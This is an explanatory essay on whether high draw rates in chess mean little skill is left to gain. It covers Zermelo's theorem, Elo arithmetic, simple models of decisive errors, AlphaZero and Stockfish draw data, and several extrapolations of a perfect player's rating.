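# What high draw rates imply about how much skill is left to gain in games

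## What is the difference between a limit on results and a limit on skill?

Chess, draughts and many other two-player board games can end in a draw, with no winner. The draw rate of a set of players is the share of their games against one another that are drawn. The best human chess players draw most of their slow games with each other, and so do the best engines (programs that play chess). *Diary STC rating list*, by the engine tester Schröder, records 16,705 draws in 27,000 games between a January 2026 version of the engine Stockfish and its rivals. Many people conclude from these high draw rates that chess has little skill left to gain.

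The ratings of humans and engines cast doubt on that conclusion. A chess player's Elo rating summarises their results. Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human, stood at 2804 in December 2026, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026), a report on the list published by the International Chess Federation (FIDE). The month before, CCRL, a group of volunteers who test engines, rated Stockfish at about 3650, which is 846 points above Carlsen's rating and 768 above his 2014 peak of 2882. Engines now play far better than grandmasters, so the draws among grandmasters did not mean that little was left to learn. It is harder to tell whether the draws among engines mean this, because a drawn game limits the result a player can get but need not limit how well the player can choose moves.

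### What Zermelo proved

The idea of a best possible result goes back to a short paper on chess that the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo published in 1913. *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* (Schwalbe and Walker, 1997) translates the paper into English and clarifies what Zermelo did and did not show. He wanted to know whether the value of a position could be defined objectively, without referring to a "perfect player", which he regarded as a psychological notion.

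Zermelo's answer uses sets of possible continuations from a given position. A set covers Black's options if, wherever Black could have played differently in one of its continuations, the set also contains a continuation that is the same up to that point and then includes Black's alternative. If some set covers Black's options and every continuation in it ends in a win for White within some fixed number of moves, White can force a win by staying within that set. If no such set exists, but some set covers Black's options and White never loses in it, White can hold a draw. (Zermelo counted play that goes on forever as a draw.) If there is no set of either kind, Black can force a win.

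Every chess position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw if both sides play without error from there. That result is called the position's theoretical value, and the claim that every position has one is the usual modern form of Zermelo's theorem. The theorem holds for games with two opposed players, a finite number of positions, no chance and no hidden information, so it covers draughts and Go but not backgammon, which uses dice, or poker.

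Zermelo's own proof had gaps, which *Introduction to Zermerlo’s 1913 and 1927b* (Larson, 2008) goes through in detail. For example, Zermelo claimed that a player who can force a win can do so in no more moves than the game has positions. He reasoned that a longer win would repeat a position, so the player could have skipped the moves in between. The Hungarian mathematician Dénes Kőnig objected that this works only if the opponent replies in the same way both times. Kőnig and Zermelo each found a way to repair the argument, and László Kalmár soon afterwards proved the three-way result for a wider class of games, including some with infinitely many possible moves on a single turn.

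None of this shows which label a given position has. Zermelo wrote that the value of the starting position was "still open", and he thought that chess would stop being a game if somebody settled the question.

In principle, one can work out the labels backwards from the finished positions, whose results the rules fix. A position is a win for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and a loss if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. When repeating this step adds no new wins or losses, the remaining positions are draws. Schwalbe and Walker point out that Zermelo never used this method, though textbooks often credit him with it.

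To solve a game is to carry out this work, or enough of it, and there are degrees of success:

- An ultra-weak solution is a proof of the starting position's value, which may come without a single good move attached.
- A weak solution adds a practical procedure that secures that value from the start against any opponent.
- A strong solution has such a procedure for every legal position.

A proof that a winning strategy exists may not show how to win. In Hex, two players race to connect opposite sides of a board, and draws are impossible. On any square board, the first player must have a winning strategy. If the second player had one, the first player could make an arbitrary move and then follow that strategy, since an extra piece never hurts in Hex. This proof doesn't help the first player choose a move.

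Chess has not been solved, even ultra-weakly. It has about 4.8 × 10^44 legal positions, and complete databases of theoretical values exist only for positions with seven or fewer pieces, including the kings. Most experts believe that the starting position is a draw, but they base this on the results of strong players' games. No one has proved even that White, who moves first, can always avoid losing. The proof would be easy if the rules let a player pass. White would play a winning move if there was one and otherwise pass, leaving Black in the mirror image of a position with no winning move. But the rules forbid passing, and in many chess positions a player loses because they have to move. Some later writers have credited Zermelo with showing that the first player cannot lose, an error that Schwalbe and Walker correct.

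### Two ceilings

Theoretical values let us define a mistake exactly. A decisive error is a move that worsens the theoretical value for the player who makes it, from a win to a draw, a draw to a loss, or a win to a loss. "Perfect play" in the strict sense requires only that a player be error-free, which means never making a decisive error and choosing among the remaining moves in any way, even at random.

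Error-free play is a weaker standard than it sounds. Zermelo's standard was stricter, since he also counted a move as incorrect if it only delayed a certain win or hastened a certain loss. An error-free player in a won position can make any move that keeps the win, even one that delays it. Chess limits the delay by letting a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. A move that throws away the win by letting the opponent reach that point is a decisive error.

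Noughts and crosses has only a few thousand positions, and perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Most people stop making decisive errors after an afternoon's practice, and two such people draw every game. They have both reached the outcome ceiling, which is the best result that the rules and the opponent's play allow at any level of skill. They have also reached the skill ceiling, the level beyond which a player can't get better at choosing moves, at least against an opponent who knows the game. Their 100% draw rate therefore does coincide with having nothing left to learn. Nearly everyone has had this experience as a child, which may be why people so readily infer from draws that no skill is left to gain.

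Chess has about 10^44 positions and is commonly believed to be a theoretical draw, like noughts and crosses. If it is, the outcome ceiling against an error-free opponent is half a point in both games, and no amount of study will raise it. The skill ceiling is higher in chess because nobody can store or calculate the values of more than a tiny fraction of its positions. Every player therefore makes decisive errors sometimes and could improve by making fewer.

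Two masters of this large game might still draw nearly every time. In some of those draws, neither player would make a decisive error. In others, White would slip into a lost position, and Black would then miss the win and let White draw. If the starting position is a draw with perfect play, a drawn game contains either no decisive errors or at least two, and the result alone doesn't show which.

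The outcome ceiling also depends on the opponent. Against someone who will make a decisive error and have no chance to recover, the ceiling is a win. A player who can do no better than draw against one opponent may be able to beat another without any change in skill.

Headroom is the distance between present play and the best possible play. It can be measured in points per game, decisive errors per game or rating points, and the answers can differ greatly, so the measure always needs to be stated. Suppose a player draws every game against an error-free opponent. The player has no headroom in points against that opponent, but might have a lot when it is measured in errors across all the positions that could arise, because the opponent may never have steered towards the sharp, crowded positions in which the player regularly goes wrong.

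### What an Elo rating measures

Chess players mostly talk about headroom in rating points, so it matters what those are. The system takes its name from Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physicist. An Elo rating is a number fitted to results so that the difference between two players predicts their average score, where a win counts as one point, a draw as half a point and a loss as nothing. For a player rated d points above the opponent, the prediction is

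expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

When d = 0, the formula gives an expected score of one half. When d = 200, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316 and 1/1.316 is about 0.76, so a player rated 200 points above the opponent should score about 76%.

The formula fixes only the average score. A player could score 76 points from 100 games with 76 wins and 24 losses, or with 52 wins, 48 draws and no losses, and the implied rating gap would be the same. Yet these are very different matches, and arguably they show very different relations between the two players.

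The formula also uses only the difference between ratings, so adding a thousand points to every player in a pool would leave every prediction unchanged. A rating therefore means something only relative to the pool of players whose games produced it. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gave Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 in Fischer Random chess, in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order, and 3829 in another variant called Chess324. Because these ratings come from two separate lists, the 264-point gap does not measure a difference in how well the program plays the two variants.

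The 846-point gap between Carlsen and Stockfish calls for the same caution. Carlsen earned his rating against people, while Stockfish earned its rating against other engines, with 15 minutes for every 40 moves, and the two groups hardly ever play each other. A Swedish association of engine testers did tie its rating list to human ratings through games against people, but that was in 2000. At face value, the gap gives Stockfish an expected score of 99.2%, or about three draws and no wins for Carlsen in 200 games. The real score could well differ, though nobody expects the match to be close.

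Ratings are calculated from results, so whatever limits results also limits ratings. If two players draw all their games with each other, their ratings based on those games will be equal, whether they both play without errors or both make errors that neither can exploit.

It is unclear what a high draw rate measures. More draws could mean that players make fewer decisive errors, that they still make them but their opponents can't take advantage, or that they choose to play safe. The results of games between fallible players also don't show how far present play is from errorless play. Estimating that requires either a way of extrapolating or positions whose theoretical value is already known.

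Errorless play may not be the most that skill can achieve. In noughts and crosses, every opening move keeps the draw, so an error-free player may start anywhere. But an opening move in the corner leaves the opponent only one safe reply out of eight, the centre square, while an opening move in the centre leaves four. The corner is therefore the better move against an opponent who picks squares at random. Lost positions give a stronger reason for doubt. When every move loses against correct play, no move can make the result worse, so a chess player could give away the queen and still count as error-free.

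## Why do stronger players draw more often?

Stronger players draw more often in most kinds of chess for which figures exist. The highest draw rates are in correspondence chess, where players have weeks or even months for a move and are usually allowed to consult engines. *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (Glickman, 2025) reports that about 95% of games between the top-rated players of the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) end in a draw.

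### Draw rates at different levels of play

The ICCF had asked Glickman, a statistician, for a new rating system. He took all of its games from 2016 to 2022 in which the players' ratings differed by exactly 50 points, which gave him 149,731 games between players of similar strength. He then fitted a curve for how the log-odds of a draw change with the players' average rating. The odds of a draw are the number of draws per decisive game (a game with a winner), so a draw rate of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds.

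The curve is close to a straight line, so each equal step in rating multiplies the odds of a draw by about the same factor. For example, if one step raises the odds from 1:1 to 3:1, the next raises them to 9:1 and the one after that to 27:1. These odds correspond to draw rates of 50%, 75%, 90% and 96%.

Glickman's rating system, which the ICCF adopted in 2023, has this pattern built in. For two players of equal strength θ, and leaving aside the advantage of moving first, it implies

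log-odds of a draw = β₀ + β₁θ − log 2

If β₁ is zero, equal players draw equally often at every level. If it is positive, they draw more as they get stronger.

The fitted curve flattens slightly at the highest ratings, where Glickman suggests that draws are nearly inevitable. But log-odds grow without limit as the draw rate approaches 100%, so the flattening means that decisive games disappear more slowly than the trend at lower ratings would predict. Part of the reason may be that so many draws make ratings a weaker guide to differences in strength.

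Glickman attributes the draws to top players' use of powerful engines, since it is very hard to gain an advantage when both sides make near-optimal moves. This is plausible, but his data contain results but not moves, so we can't tell from them how close to optimal the moves were. The strongest correspondence players are also the most likely to rely on engines, so the data don't separate the effect of playing well from the effect of consulting similar engines.

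Thinking time allows a cleaner comparison, because it can be changed while the player stays the same. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) took AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that had learned chess by playing against itself, and had it play itself 10,000 times at one second a move and 1,000 times at one minute a move. To keep it from playing nearly the same game every time, they made it choose the first 20 plies of each game (a ply is one move by one side) at random, favouring the moves its search had examined most.

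At one second a move, 88.2% of the games ended in a draw, and at one minute 97.9% did. White's wins fell from 7.7% of games to 1.8%, and Black's from 4.1% to 0.3%. With sixty times as much thinking time, the share of decisive games fell by more than four-fifths. Some of this drop may come from the random openings, which may have been sounder in the slower games because a longer search also changes which moves the program examines most. The figures also come from a 2020 engine, not today's best.

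Human players draw far less often. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (Ben-Moshe and Genesove, 2026) analysed 3.9 million slow tournament games from March 2015 to November 2023. Before the Covid pandemic, two players rated 1700 drew about 27% of their games, and two players rated 2300 drew about 40%.

The draw rate across all these games was about 24% until early 2020 and about 28% after regular tournaments resumed. Stockfish 12 came out in between, in September 2020. It was the first version of the free engine to evaluate positions with a neural network, and it was about 130 rating points stronger than the previous version in games between engines.

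A change in who was playing explains little of the rise. Among pairs who met both before and after the interruption, with the same player having White, the draw rate rose by about four percentage points. After the interruption, two players rated 2000 drew about as often as two players rated 2144 had before. Yet the median rating fell slightly, from 1951 to 1928. Extra draws need not change anyone's average score, so a whole population can play better without its Elo ratings changing.

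Ben-Moshe and Genesove treat the new engine only as a possible explanation. They didn't observe the moves, the choice of openings, the players' preparation or their use of engines. The engine was also released during the pandemic, and they can't rule out that players returned with a different attitude to risk or draw offers. Even if the engine is the cause, players may have learned to make better moves, or both players in a game may have memorised the same safe lines from it.

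Deliberately weakened engines don't follow the pattern reliably. Flick, Jensen and colleagues (2026) collected 17,400 games for *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look*. Both sides in each game were Stockfish 15.1 at the same strength setting, which weakens the engine by adding a random bias to its choice of move. The draw rate was 1.1% at the lowest of three settings, 12.8% at the middle one and 16.2% at the highest.

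They then repeated the experiment with 1,800 games on a different computer, using a newly written program to run them. This time the draw rates were 18.8%, 12.7% and 24.2%, so the lowest setting drew more often than the middle one. Because both the computer and the program had changed, it is unclear which made the difference.

The settings' labels (1320, 2000 and 2500) also weren't a consistent scale of strength. The 2500 setting scored almost the same against the other two, 93.8% against the 2000 setting and 93.9% against the 1320 setting, even though the 2000 setting won all 200 of its games against the 1320 setting.

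In the repeat, the lowest setting produced 113 draws. Of these, 46 ended because too few pieces remained for a checkmate, and 35 reached a limit of 150 moves by each side, which the researchers scored as a draw. Flick and colleagues don't know why the games went this way, but good play was not the reason, because the lowest setting lost all 200 of its games against the next setting up.

### How errors turn into decisive games

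If the starting position is a theoretical draw, as most experts believe, a player can lose only by making a decisive error, which is a move that turns a drawn position into a lost one. Even then, the opponent must play well enough to keep the win. Many poor moves are only inaccuracies, which make the position harder to play but don't change its theoretical value. A player can give up space, misplace a piece or even lose a pawn and still be able to hold the draw with correct play.

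The simplest model ignores everything except that crossing. Suppose that each side, independently of the other, makes a losing error in a share p of games, where a losing error is a decisive error that costs the game unless the opponent makes one too. A game then has a winner when exactly one side makes a losing error:

share of decisive games = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

If 95% of games are draws, 2p(1 − p) = 0.05, so p, each player's chance of making a losing error in a game, is about 2.6%, or one game in 39. For AlphaZero, the model gives a p of 6.3% at one second a move and 1.1% at one minute a move. *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero*, a later account of the same experiment, reports a median length of 68 moves for the one-minute games. At that length, each side made about one losing error in every 6,400 of its moves.

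The model can't describe most human chess. The expression 2p(1 − p) is never larger than one half, so the model can't produce a draw rate below 50%, and the tournament players in Ben-Moshe and Genesove's data draw much less often. Weaker players make several decisive errors in a game, and the lead can change hands.

A slightly richer model allows for this. Suppose that each side makes decisive errors at a steady rate, equal to n over the length of a game, for as long as it has something to lose. In a drawn position either side can slip into a loss. In a won position only the player who is winning can make a decisive error, and it takes the game back to a draw. The share of games that finish as draws is then

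draw rate = 1/3 + (2/3)e^(−3n)

When n is small, the draw rate is about 1 − 2n, and a draw rate of 95% again gives an n of 2.6%. When n is large, the draw rate approaches one third, because after many errors the game is equally likely to end in any of its three states. The 40% draw rate of players rated 2300 corresponds to an n of about 0.77. Even the richer model can't produce the 27% draw rate of players rated 1700, which is below one third, probably because these players lose drawn positions more easily than they spoil won ones.

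AlphaZero's results contradict both models' assumption that the error rate depends only on the player. Fitting the simple model to the games at one second a move, with a separate p for each side, gives about 4% for White and 8% for Black, even though the same program played both sides with the same time to think. Black probably starts nearer to the boundary between a draw and a loss because it moves second, so some inaccuracies that White can make without losing would lose the game for Black.

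### Three causes of the same draw rate

It helps to split p into three factors. Let k be the average number of critical decisions that a player faces in a game, where a decision is critical if some tempting move would be a decisive error. Let c be the chance of going wrong at each one, and u the share of those errors that the opponent punishes. As long as the result is small,

p ≈ k × c × u

Very different players can reach the same p. The numbers in the table are invented to show this.

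| Cause of the draws | Critical decisions per game (k) | Chance of error at each (c) | Share of errors punished (u) | p | Draw rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few errors | 25 | 0.1% | 100% | 2.5% | 95% |
| Wide margin | 0.5 | 5% | 100% | 2.5% | 95% |
| Shared misjudgement | 5 | 5% | 10% | 2.5% | 95% |

The player who makes few errors has little left to learn about critical decisions. The other two make errors on those decisions 50 times as often, but their results against each other don't show this.

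Stronger players may draw more often because they make few errors, which is how Glickman explains the draws in correspondence chess. AlphaZero's games partly support this explanation. The number of decisive games fell sharply when the program had one minute a move instead of one second. Longer thinking time should help a player punish errors as well as avoid them, and better punishment alone would produce more decisive games, so the program was probably making fewer decisive errors at the slower speed. The comparison doesn't show how many errors remained at that speed.

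How badly a player can play and still draw depends partly on the game's rules. Tomašev and colleagues trained AlphaZero from scratch on nine altered versions of chess. In Torpedo chess, pawns can advance two squares from anywhere on the board. In Pawn-back chess, pawns can move back one square, but not past their starting row. At one second a move, AlphaZero drew 71.9% of its games at Torpedo, 88.2% at ordinary chess and 91.6% at Pawn-back. At one minute a move, it drew 89.4%, 97.9% and 99.0%, respectively.

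The researchers trained every version of the program in the same way and assumed that all of them reached a similar strength, although they had no outside opponents to test this against. The difference in draw rates therefore shouldn't be taken to mean that the program is more skilled at Pawn-back than at Torpedo. They also suggest that some variants are harder to play. If so, part of the difference would come from more errors at each critical decision rather than from a narrower margin.

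Stalemate, which people often blame for draws, has little effect on the draw rate. In ordinary chess the game is a draw if the player to move has no legal move and is not in check, so a losing side can sometimes escape defeat. When the researchers made stalemate a win for the side that forced it, the draw rate fell only from 88.2% to 86.1% at one second a move, and from 97.9% to 97.1% at one minute. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who took part in the study, judged that a defender can almost always manage without the stalemate rule.

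**Opponents may share misjudgements or fail to press.** The simple model's weakest assumption is that the two players err independently. Failing to take a win is also a decisive error, and in the table's third row, an opponent who judged the position independently would overlook the win only about 5% of the time. For 90% of errors to go unpunished, both players have to be wrong about the same thing. More than a third of the draws in that row would then contain a missed win.

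This is a serious possibility when AlphaZero plays itself, because one neural network judges the position for both sides. The same may be true of top correspondence players if they consult the same few engines, and of tournament players who prepare with the same version of Stockfish.

In the 1990s, chess engines shared a misjudgement about the Berlin Defence, an opening for Black that leads to an early endgame. Kramnik recalls, in the study by Tomašev and colleagues, that they rated White as clearly better there, by roughly the value of a pawn. He trusted his own assessment and used the defence successfully in his 2000 title match against Garry Kasparov. Modern engines rate most of the resulting positions as equal. An engine with the older evaluation would have tended to avoid the line as Black, so games between two such engines would seldom have tested that evaluation.

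Opponents who don't press each other can reach the same draw rate. They choose quiet openings, exchange pieces early or agree to a draw, so they face fewer critical decisions. Here the players' choices keep k small, whereas in a game with a wide margin the rules do. AlphaZero also does some of this. It strongly prefers the Berlin Defence when White opens by advancing the king's pawn two squares, and the line it favours is a known equaliser that tends to lead to drawish positions.

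### Observations that would separate the causes

If games from the same position end in different results, some of them contain errors, even if nobody knows the position's theoretical value. Two error-free players would get the same result from that position every time. The number of games that differ from the most common result is therefore the minimum number that contain a decisive error.

*Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* reports 1,000 games played at one second a move from the Dutch Defence, a somewhat inferior opening for Black, with AlphaZero choosing its preferred move throughout. White won 218, Black won 39 and 743 were drawn. At least 257 of these games contain a decisive error if the Dutch Defence is a theoretical draw, and at least 782 do if it is a win for White.

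At one second a move, 11.8% of the games from the normal starting position had a winner and 88.2% were drawn. With the same thinking time, the same program lost more than twice as many games when the opening had used up part of Black's margin, so a wide margin accounts for some of the draws. Engine testers rely on the same effect when they start matches from unbalanced openings.

Positions in which only one or two moves hold the draw can help show whether players draw because they make few errors or because the game leaves a wide margin for error. A player whose chance of error is 0.1% would hold nearly all of these positions, while a player whose chance is 5% would soon start to lose. AlphaZero seems to become more like the first player when it has longer to think. At one second a move, Black had a substantial advantage in the King's Gambit, an opening in which White offers a pawn on the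 second move, but in preliminary games with more time, most games from that opening ended in a draw.

Detecting shared misjudgements requires checking the drawn games for missed wins. Many draws will contain one if the players share misjudgements, but almost none will if the players make few errors or the margin is wide. The check needs a way to evaluate positions that doesn't have the players' blind spots. For endings with few pieces, tablebases, which are complete databases of theoretical values, give exact evaluations. Earlier in the game, the best available option is a stronger engine, which may have the same blind spots as the players.

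Another way to test whether the draws came from a lack of errors is to change the opponent. Suppose AlphaZero with one second a move played AlphaZero with one minute a move. Under the simple model, the fast copy makes a losing error in about 6.3% of its games, so the slow copy should win about 6% of the time. If the slow copy won 20%, then when two fast copies played each other, they must have failed to punish each other's errors or failed to create difficulties for each other. Either would count against the view that they drew because they made few errors.

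A match against a different engine of the same strength would also help test whether an engine draws against itself partly because both sides misjudge the same positions. In Schröder's list, the January 2026 version of Stockfish drew 62% of its games against other engines, far below AlphaZero's draw rate against itself. That gap is weak evidence of shared misjudgement, because weaker opponents and short time limits could also explain it.

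We lack the evidence from the moves themselves that would help explain why human draws rose after 2020. If players had become more accurate, their moves would have improved even after the game left familiar opening lines. Games would instead have followed those lines for longer, with later moves of about the same quality, if players had mainly memorised the same lines.

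## How high could the rating of a perfect player be?

If the starting position in chess is a theoretical draw, a perfect player will always win or draw from it. We can therefore calculate how much higher the perfect player's rating could be than anyone else's.

Suppose an opponent loses a share q of its games against the perfect player and draws the rest. The perfect player's average score is then

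q + (1 − q)/2 = (1 + q)/2

The opponent's average score is (1 − q)/2. In the Elo formula, the ratio of the two scores is 10^(d/400), where d is the rating gap, which gives

d = 400 · log₁₀((1 + q)/(1 − q))

| Games the opponent loses (q) | Games it draws | Perfect player's score | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 52.5% | 17 |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 191 |
| 90% | 10% | 95% | 512 |
| 99% | 1% | 99.5% | 920 |

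The formula holds for any match in which one side never loses. In 2017 AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing 72. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan (2017) points out in *Truth From Zero?* that this amounts to a rating lead of 100 points. The result doesn't show that AlphaZero was perfect, because a player can make decisive errors and still go unbeaten for 100 games.

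### What the arithmetic proves

A player who drew 95% of games against a perfect player would be rated within 17 points of it. We can't conclude the same about two equal players who draw 95% of their games, because equals score 50% against each other however often they draw. We therefore can't use their draw rate to work out how far either of them is from a third player.

Under the independent-error model, a player who draws 95% of games with its equals makes a losing error in 2.6% of them. Suppose a stronger opponent presses, and the player makes losing errors ten times as often, in 26% of games. This could happen because the player faces ten times as many critical decisions, or because the opponent punishes every error while the player's equals punish only one in ten. If the stronger side makes no losing errors, the player loses 26% of the games and is about 90 points behind. If the player's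 error rate had stayed at 2.6%, it would be only 9 points behind, with the same results against its equals.

At the other extreme, a perfect player can have almost the same rating as an imperfect one. *How strong are computer chess players* (2019) describes a hypothetical match in which a perfect player wins 12 games against an almost perfect one, loses none and draws 123,765. By the formula, their ratings would differ by about 0.03 points.

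Large rating gaps are hard to measure because the estimates depend on rare draws. An opponent who draws one game in 100 and loses the rest is 920 points behind, and one who draws one in 1,000 is 1,320 points behind. Telling these two opponents apart takes at least hundreds of games. If an opponent loses every game, the results only show a minimum gap, which depends on the number of games played.

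All of this assumes that chess is a draw with perfect play. If White can force a win, every drawn game contains at least one decisive error, so engines that draw 95% of their games make such errors in at least 95% of them. Peter Gerdes raised this possibility in a comment on *Truth From Zero?*. He argued that if White also had only one winning move at each turn, an engine would rarely get through a whole game without a mistake, and it would be hard to believe that a perfect player's rating was only slightly above the engines'.

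### Ceilings that rest on a few draws

The formula turns a guess about how often a known player would draw with a perfect player into an upper limit on ratings. Regan (2012) used it in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium* to defend an estimate just below 3600. If a player rated 2800, such as Kramnik, could draw one game in fifty against a perfect player, no opponent could be rated more than 798 points higher, which puts the limit at 3598.

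In 2017 he based the ceiling on engines instead. He postulated that the best programs, with a little randomness added to their choice of move, would score at least 10–15% against any opponent at all. The randomness matters because an opponent who knew a fixed program in advance could steer towards positions in which it was certain to go wrong. The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) then rated Stockfish at 3226, so these scores put the limit between about 3530 and 3610. (Regan described them as two or three draws in every 20 games, but a draw is worth half a point, so it would take four to six.)

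Regan's seminar notes at the University at Buffalo, *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), give a higher estimate. He calls a player "top-class" if it scores at least 25% on average against every possible opponent, and he finds it plausible that the best engines already do this when they have plenty of time. If Stockfish 17 does, no player can be rated more than about 200 points above it, which would put the limit in the 3800s.

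The ceiling follows from the score, but the score itself is an assumption. Regan has said that a program scoring more than 90% against the randomised engine would refute the 2017 version of this assumption. Matches can't confirm it, because the engine would have to play every possible opponent.

*Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* (Friedel, 2026) makes a similar argument with less arithmetic. Friedel, a co-founder of the chess software company ChessBase, predicts that no player of any kind will ever exceed 4000. He argues that chess is essentially a draw and that a computer that calculates deeply enough can always get at least a draw. Players at that level could not beat each other, and he estimates that they would be rated around 4000. The article includes a curve that levels off at 4000, but Friedel asked ChatGPT to draw it that way, so it isn't evidence for his estimate.

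His argument can be made stronger, because it doesn't require any player to draw every game. If chess is a draw and some engine can draw even one game in 100 against any opponent, then no opponent's results against it can justify a lead of more than 920 points. The rating scale therefore has a ceiling that more computing power won't remove.

Players who never lose will draw with one another whatever their rating, so those draws don't show how high a perfect player's rating could be. CCRL, a group of volunteer engine testers, rates Stockfish at about 3650. A perfect player rated 4000 on the same scale would score 88% against it, by winning 76% of games and drawing the rest. Friedel gives no reason to expect a 76% win rate rather than 20% or 99%.

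### Extending the trend in draw rates

In *Perfect play*, a thread on the computer-chess forum TalkChess, Karlsson suggested estimating the ceiling by plotting engines' draw rates against their ratings, fitting a curve and reading off the rating at which all games would be drawn. Tsvetkov, in the same thread, was unconvinced and bet on a figure above 6000, because he thought programmers could still expand engines' evaluations at least fivefold.

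Another member, who posts as megamau, extrapolated the draw rates in CCRL's results, using only games between engines within 20 points of each other. A straight line reached 100% draws at a rating of about 4400. A parabola fitted better, but Kai Laskos, an engine tester, preferred the line because he suspected that the parabola fitted better only because many engines rated above 3000 were related to one another, which would inflate their draw rates. He made his own estimate of about 4450 by adding up the shrinking gains from repeatedly doubling the thinking time of the engine Komodo.

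Two forum estimates are lower. A reader who commented on Friedel's article had extrapolated draw rates in computer games around 2010, as ratings and time limits increased, and arrived at 3800, but now thinks 3700 may be closer. In *Doubling of time control*, another TalkChess thread, Laskos put the level at which Komodo would draw every game against itself at 3700–3800. He expected such an engine to be very nearly, but not completely, unbeatable from the normal starting position. He later withdrew some of his general claims about how draw rates, ratings and thinking time are related.

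The highest figure comes from *God's Chess Rating* (Rutman, 2021), which plots humans and engines together. Its line reaches 100% at a rating of 5,237. Rutman considers this a lower bound because he expects the curve to flatten as it approaches 100%.

Most of the spread in the estimates comes from the assumed shape of the curve relating draw rate to rating. In Ben-Moshe and Genesove's pre-pandemic data, the draw rate between equals was about 27% at a rating of 1700 and about 40% at 2300. A straight line through these two points reaches 100% at about 5,070, close to Rutman's figure. But in Glickman's correspondence data, the log-odds of a draw rose in nearly a straight line. A straight line through the log-odds at the same two points gives a draw rate of only 91% at 5,070 and 99% at about 7,400, and it never reaches 100%. Two points are far too few for a serious estimate, but they show that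 the same data can imply a ceiling of about 5,070 or no ceiling, depending on the curve.

Even a correct curve would only give the rating at which equally matched players always draw, and a perfect player's rating could be higher. The chess programmer H. G. Muller made this objection in Karlsson's thread. He argued that closely matched players may draw every game because their imperfections differ too little to move the game out of the range of drawn positions, and a stronger opponent might still beat both. In *is there a maximum theoretical elo*, a thread on the chess site Lichess, one user argued on similar grounds that 5,200 is only a minimum. The perfect player may keep beating engines as they improve, and its rating would rise with each stronger opponent it beat.

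### Extending the trend in errors

Regan has also measured the moves directly. An engine compares each move played with the one that it considers best, and he averages the loss in value, measured in pawns. Stronger players lose less per move. In 2012 he fitted a straight line to players rated from 2200 to 2700:

rating = 3571 − 15,413 × average error

A player with no error would therefore be rated 3571. That is about 870 points above the strongest players used in the fit, but below CCRL's current rating for Stockfish.

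Four years later, in *When Data Serves Turkey* (2016), Regan repeated the exercise with 2.9 million positions from 48,416 games. The line fitted almost perfectly and implied a rating of at most 3200 for perfect play. Yet the engines used to evaluate the moves were rated 3337 and 3354, above that supposed maximum. He then gave less weight to errors made when one side was well ahead or behind, an adjustment he had independent reasons to make. The line fitted even better, and the estimate rose to nearly 3400. He remarked that he could have stopped at the first fit and claimed that a very large dataset put perfect play at 3200.

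A reader objected that the method only gives back the strength of the judging engine. Regan replied that he was estimating perfect play "as judged by the engine", which he had run at a depth that made it only about 3000 in strength. Zero error on this measure means full agreement with that engine, which isn't the same as making no decisive errors.

In his 2025 notes, the estimate depends heavily on the measure. Average error in games from the second half of 2024 gave 3193. The share of moves that match the engine's first choice gave more than 5000, but strong engines match each other's first choice only about 75% of the time, so a perfect player would hardly need to match one of them on every move. The straight-line fit is also in doubt. *Should These Quantities Be Linear* (Regan, 2023) reports that the relation between rating and error looked strongly linear from 1600 to 2700 but became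 nonlinear when the data were extended to cover 1000 to 2800. Regan now holds that these data alone cannot support any estimate above 3100.

### Extending the trend in search depth

A third kind of extrapolation starts from how far ahead an engine searches. In 2013 the computer scientist Diogo Ferreira had the engine Houdini 1.5a play 24,000 games against itself, with each side searching to a fixed depth between 6 and 20 plies. He converted the scores between different depths into rating differences. In games against the 20-ply version, each extra ply added 66.3 rating points.

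These gaps gave only relative strengths, so Ferreira needed one rating on the human scale. He analysed the quality of play in the 2013 Candidates Tournament, which selects a challenger for the world title, and from this estimated Houdini's rating at a search depth of 20 plies to be 2894.

If every further ply is also worth 66.3 points, and a search of 80 plies is enough to see to the end of most games, perfect play is rated

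2894 + 60 × 66.3 = 6,872

The estimate depends heavily on the assumed game length. *Chess tournament games and Elo ratings* (2014) gives about 90 plies for a typical game between evenly matched people. On the server Schach.de, games between computers averaged 128 plies between 2000 and 2007, while human games averaged 76. If we assume 128 plies instead of 80, the estimate becomes 10,054.

A more basic problem is that the straight line assumes a constant gain from each extra ply. Ferreira reported diminishing returns from extra depth, and the gain has to fall to zero once the engine plays perfectly. If each ply beyond the twentieth is worth 5% less than the one before, the estimate is about 4,100 at 80 plies and 4,150 at 128, so the length of the game hardly matters. If the decline is 2% a ply, the estimates are about 5,200 and 5,800. These rates of decline are invented, but they lead to estimates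 more than 1,000 points apart, and it would take very accurate measurements to distinguish them over a range of only 15 depths.

Depth also may not mean the same thing at 80 plies as at 20. Engines skip most of the moves at each level of the search, so a search to a nominal depth of 80 plies doesn't follow every possible game to its end and may be too shallow for perfect play. But an engine can choose a move that keeps the draw without searching to the end of the game, so a much shallower search may be enough.

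### Upper bounds from random play

Someone who picks moves at random could play a perfect game. Rutman puts the chance at one in 20^20, assuming 20 turns with 20 possible moves at each. If all those perfect games are draws and all the others are losses, the rating gap between random and perfect play is about 10,500 points.

A more cautious version assumes 40 turns and 35 legal moves at each, of which only one keeps the draw. The random player then scores at least

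½ × (1/35)^40 ≈ 8.6 × 10^(−63)

which puts perfect play at most 24,825 points higher. In a tournament of about 50 odd and mostly weak chess algorithms, a random mover earned a rating of 477, so the bound comes to about 25,300. The figure in circulation is 24,997, because somebody made a small slip in calculating the probability.

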